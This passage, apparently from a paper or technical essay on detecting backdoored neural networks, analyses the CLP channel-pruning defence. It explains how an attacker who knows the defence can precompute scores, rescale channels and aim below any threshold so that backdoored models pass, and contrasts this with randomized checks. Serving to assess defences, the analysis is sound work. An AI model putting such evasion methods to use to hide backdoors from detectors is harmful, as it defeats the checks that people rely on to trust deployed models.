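Suppose that 90% of honest models pass a test based on the score, but only 30% of backdoored models pass if their makers do not know about the test. If one model in a hundred has a backdoor, a pass lowers the probability of a backdoor from 1% to about 0.3%. If the attackers know about the test and make sure that 90% of their models pass, a pass leaves the probability at 1%.

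The attacker can do this because anyone who calculates the score gets the same result. Before releasing a model, the attacker can calculate it and see whether the defender would notice anything. Passing this check may also be easy, since rescaling can change a channel's score without changing what the network computes.

The attacks in the 2022 evaluation by Zheng and colleagues predated CLP, so their designers had no reason to avoid high scores. The results are informative about attackers who use standard methods without considering CLP, but they provide little information about a supplier who checks the model against CLP.

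Keeping the threshold $u$ secret would help only a little, because an attacker could aim for scores low enough to pass at any reasonable threshold. The method for linear tasks is more robust because the defender picks the random points after the attacker has delivered the model, so even an attacker who knows the whole procedure can't know which answers to corrupt. CLP makes no random choices, so an attacker who knows $u$ can predict exactly which channels it will delete.
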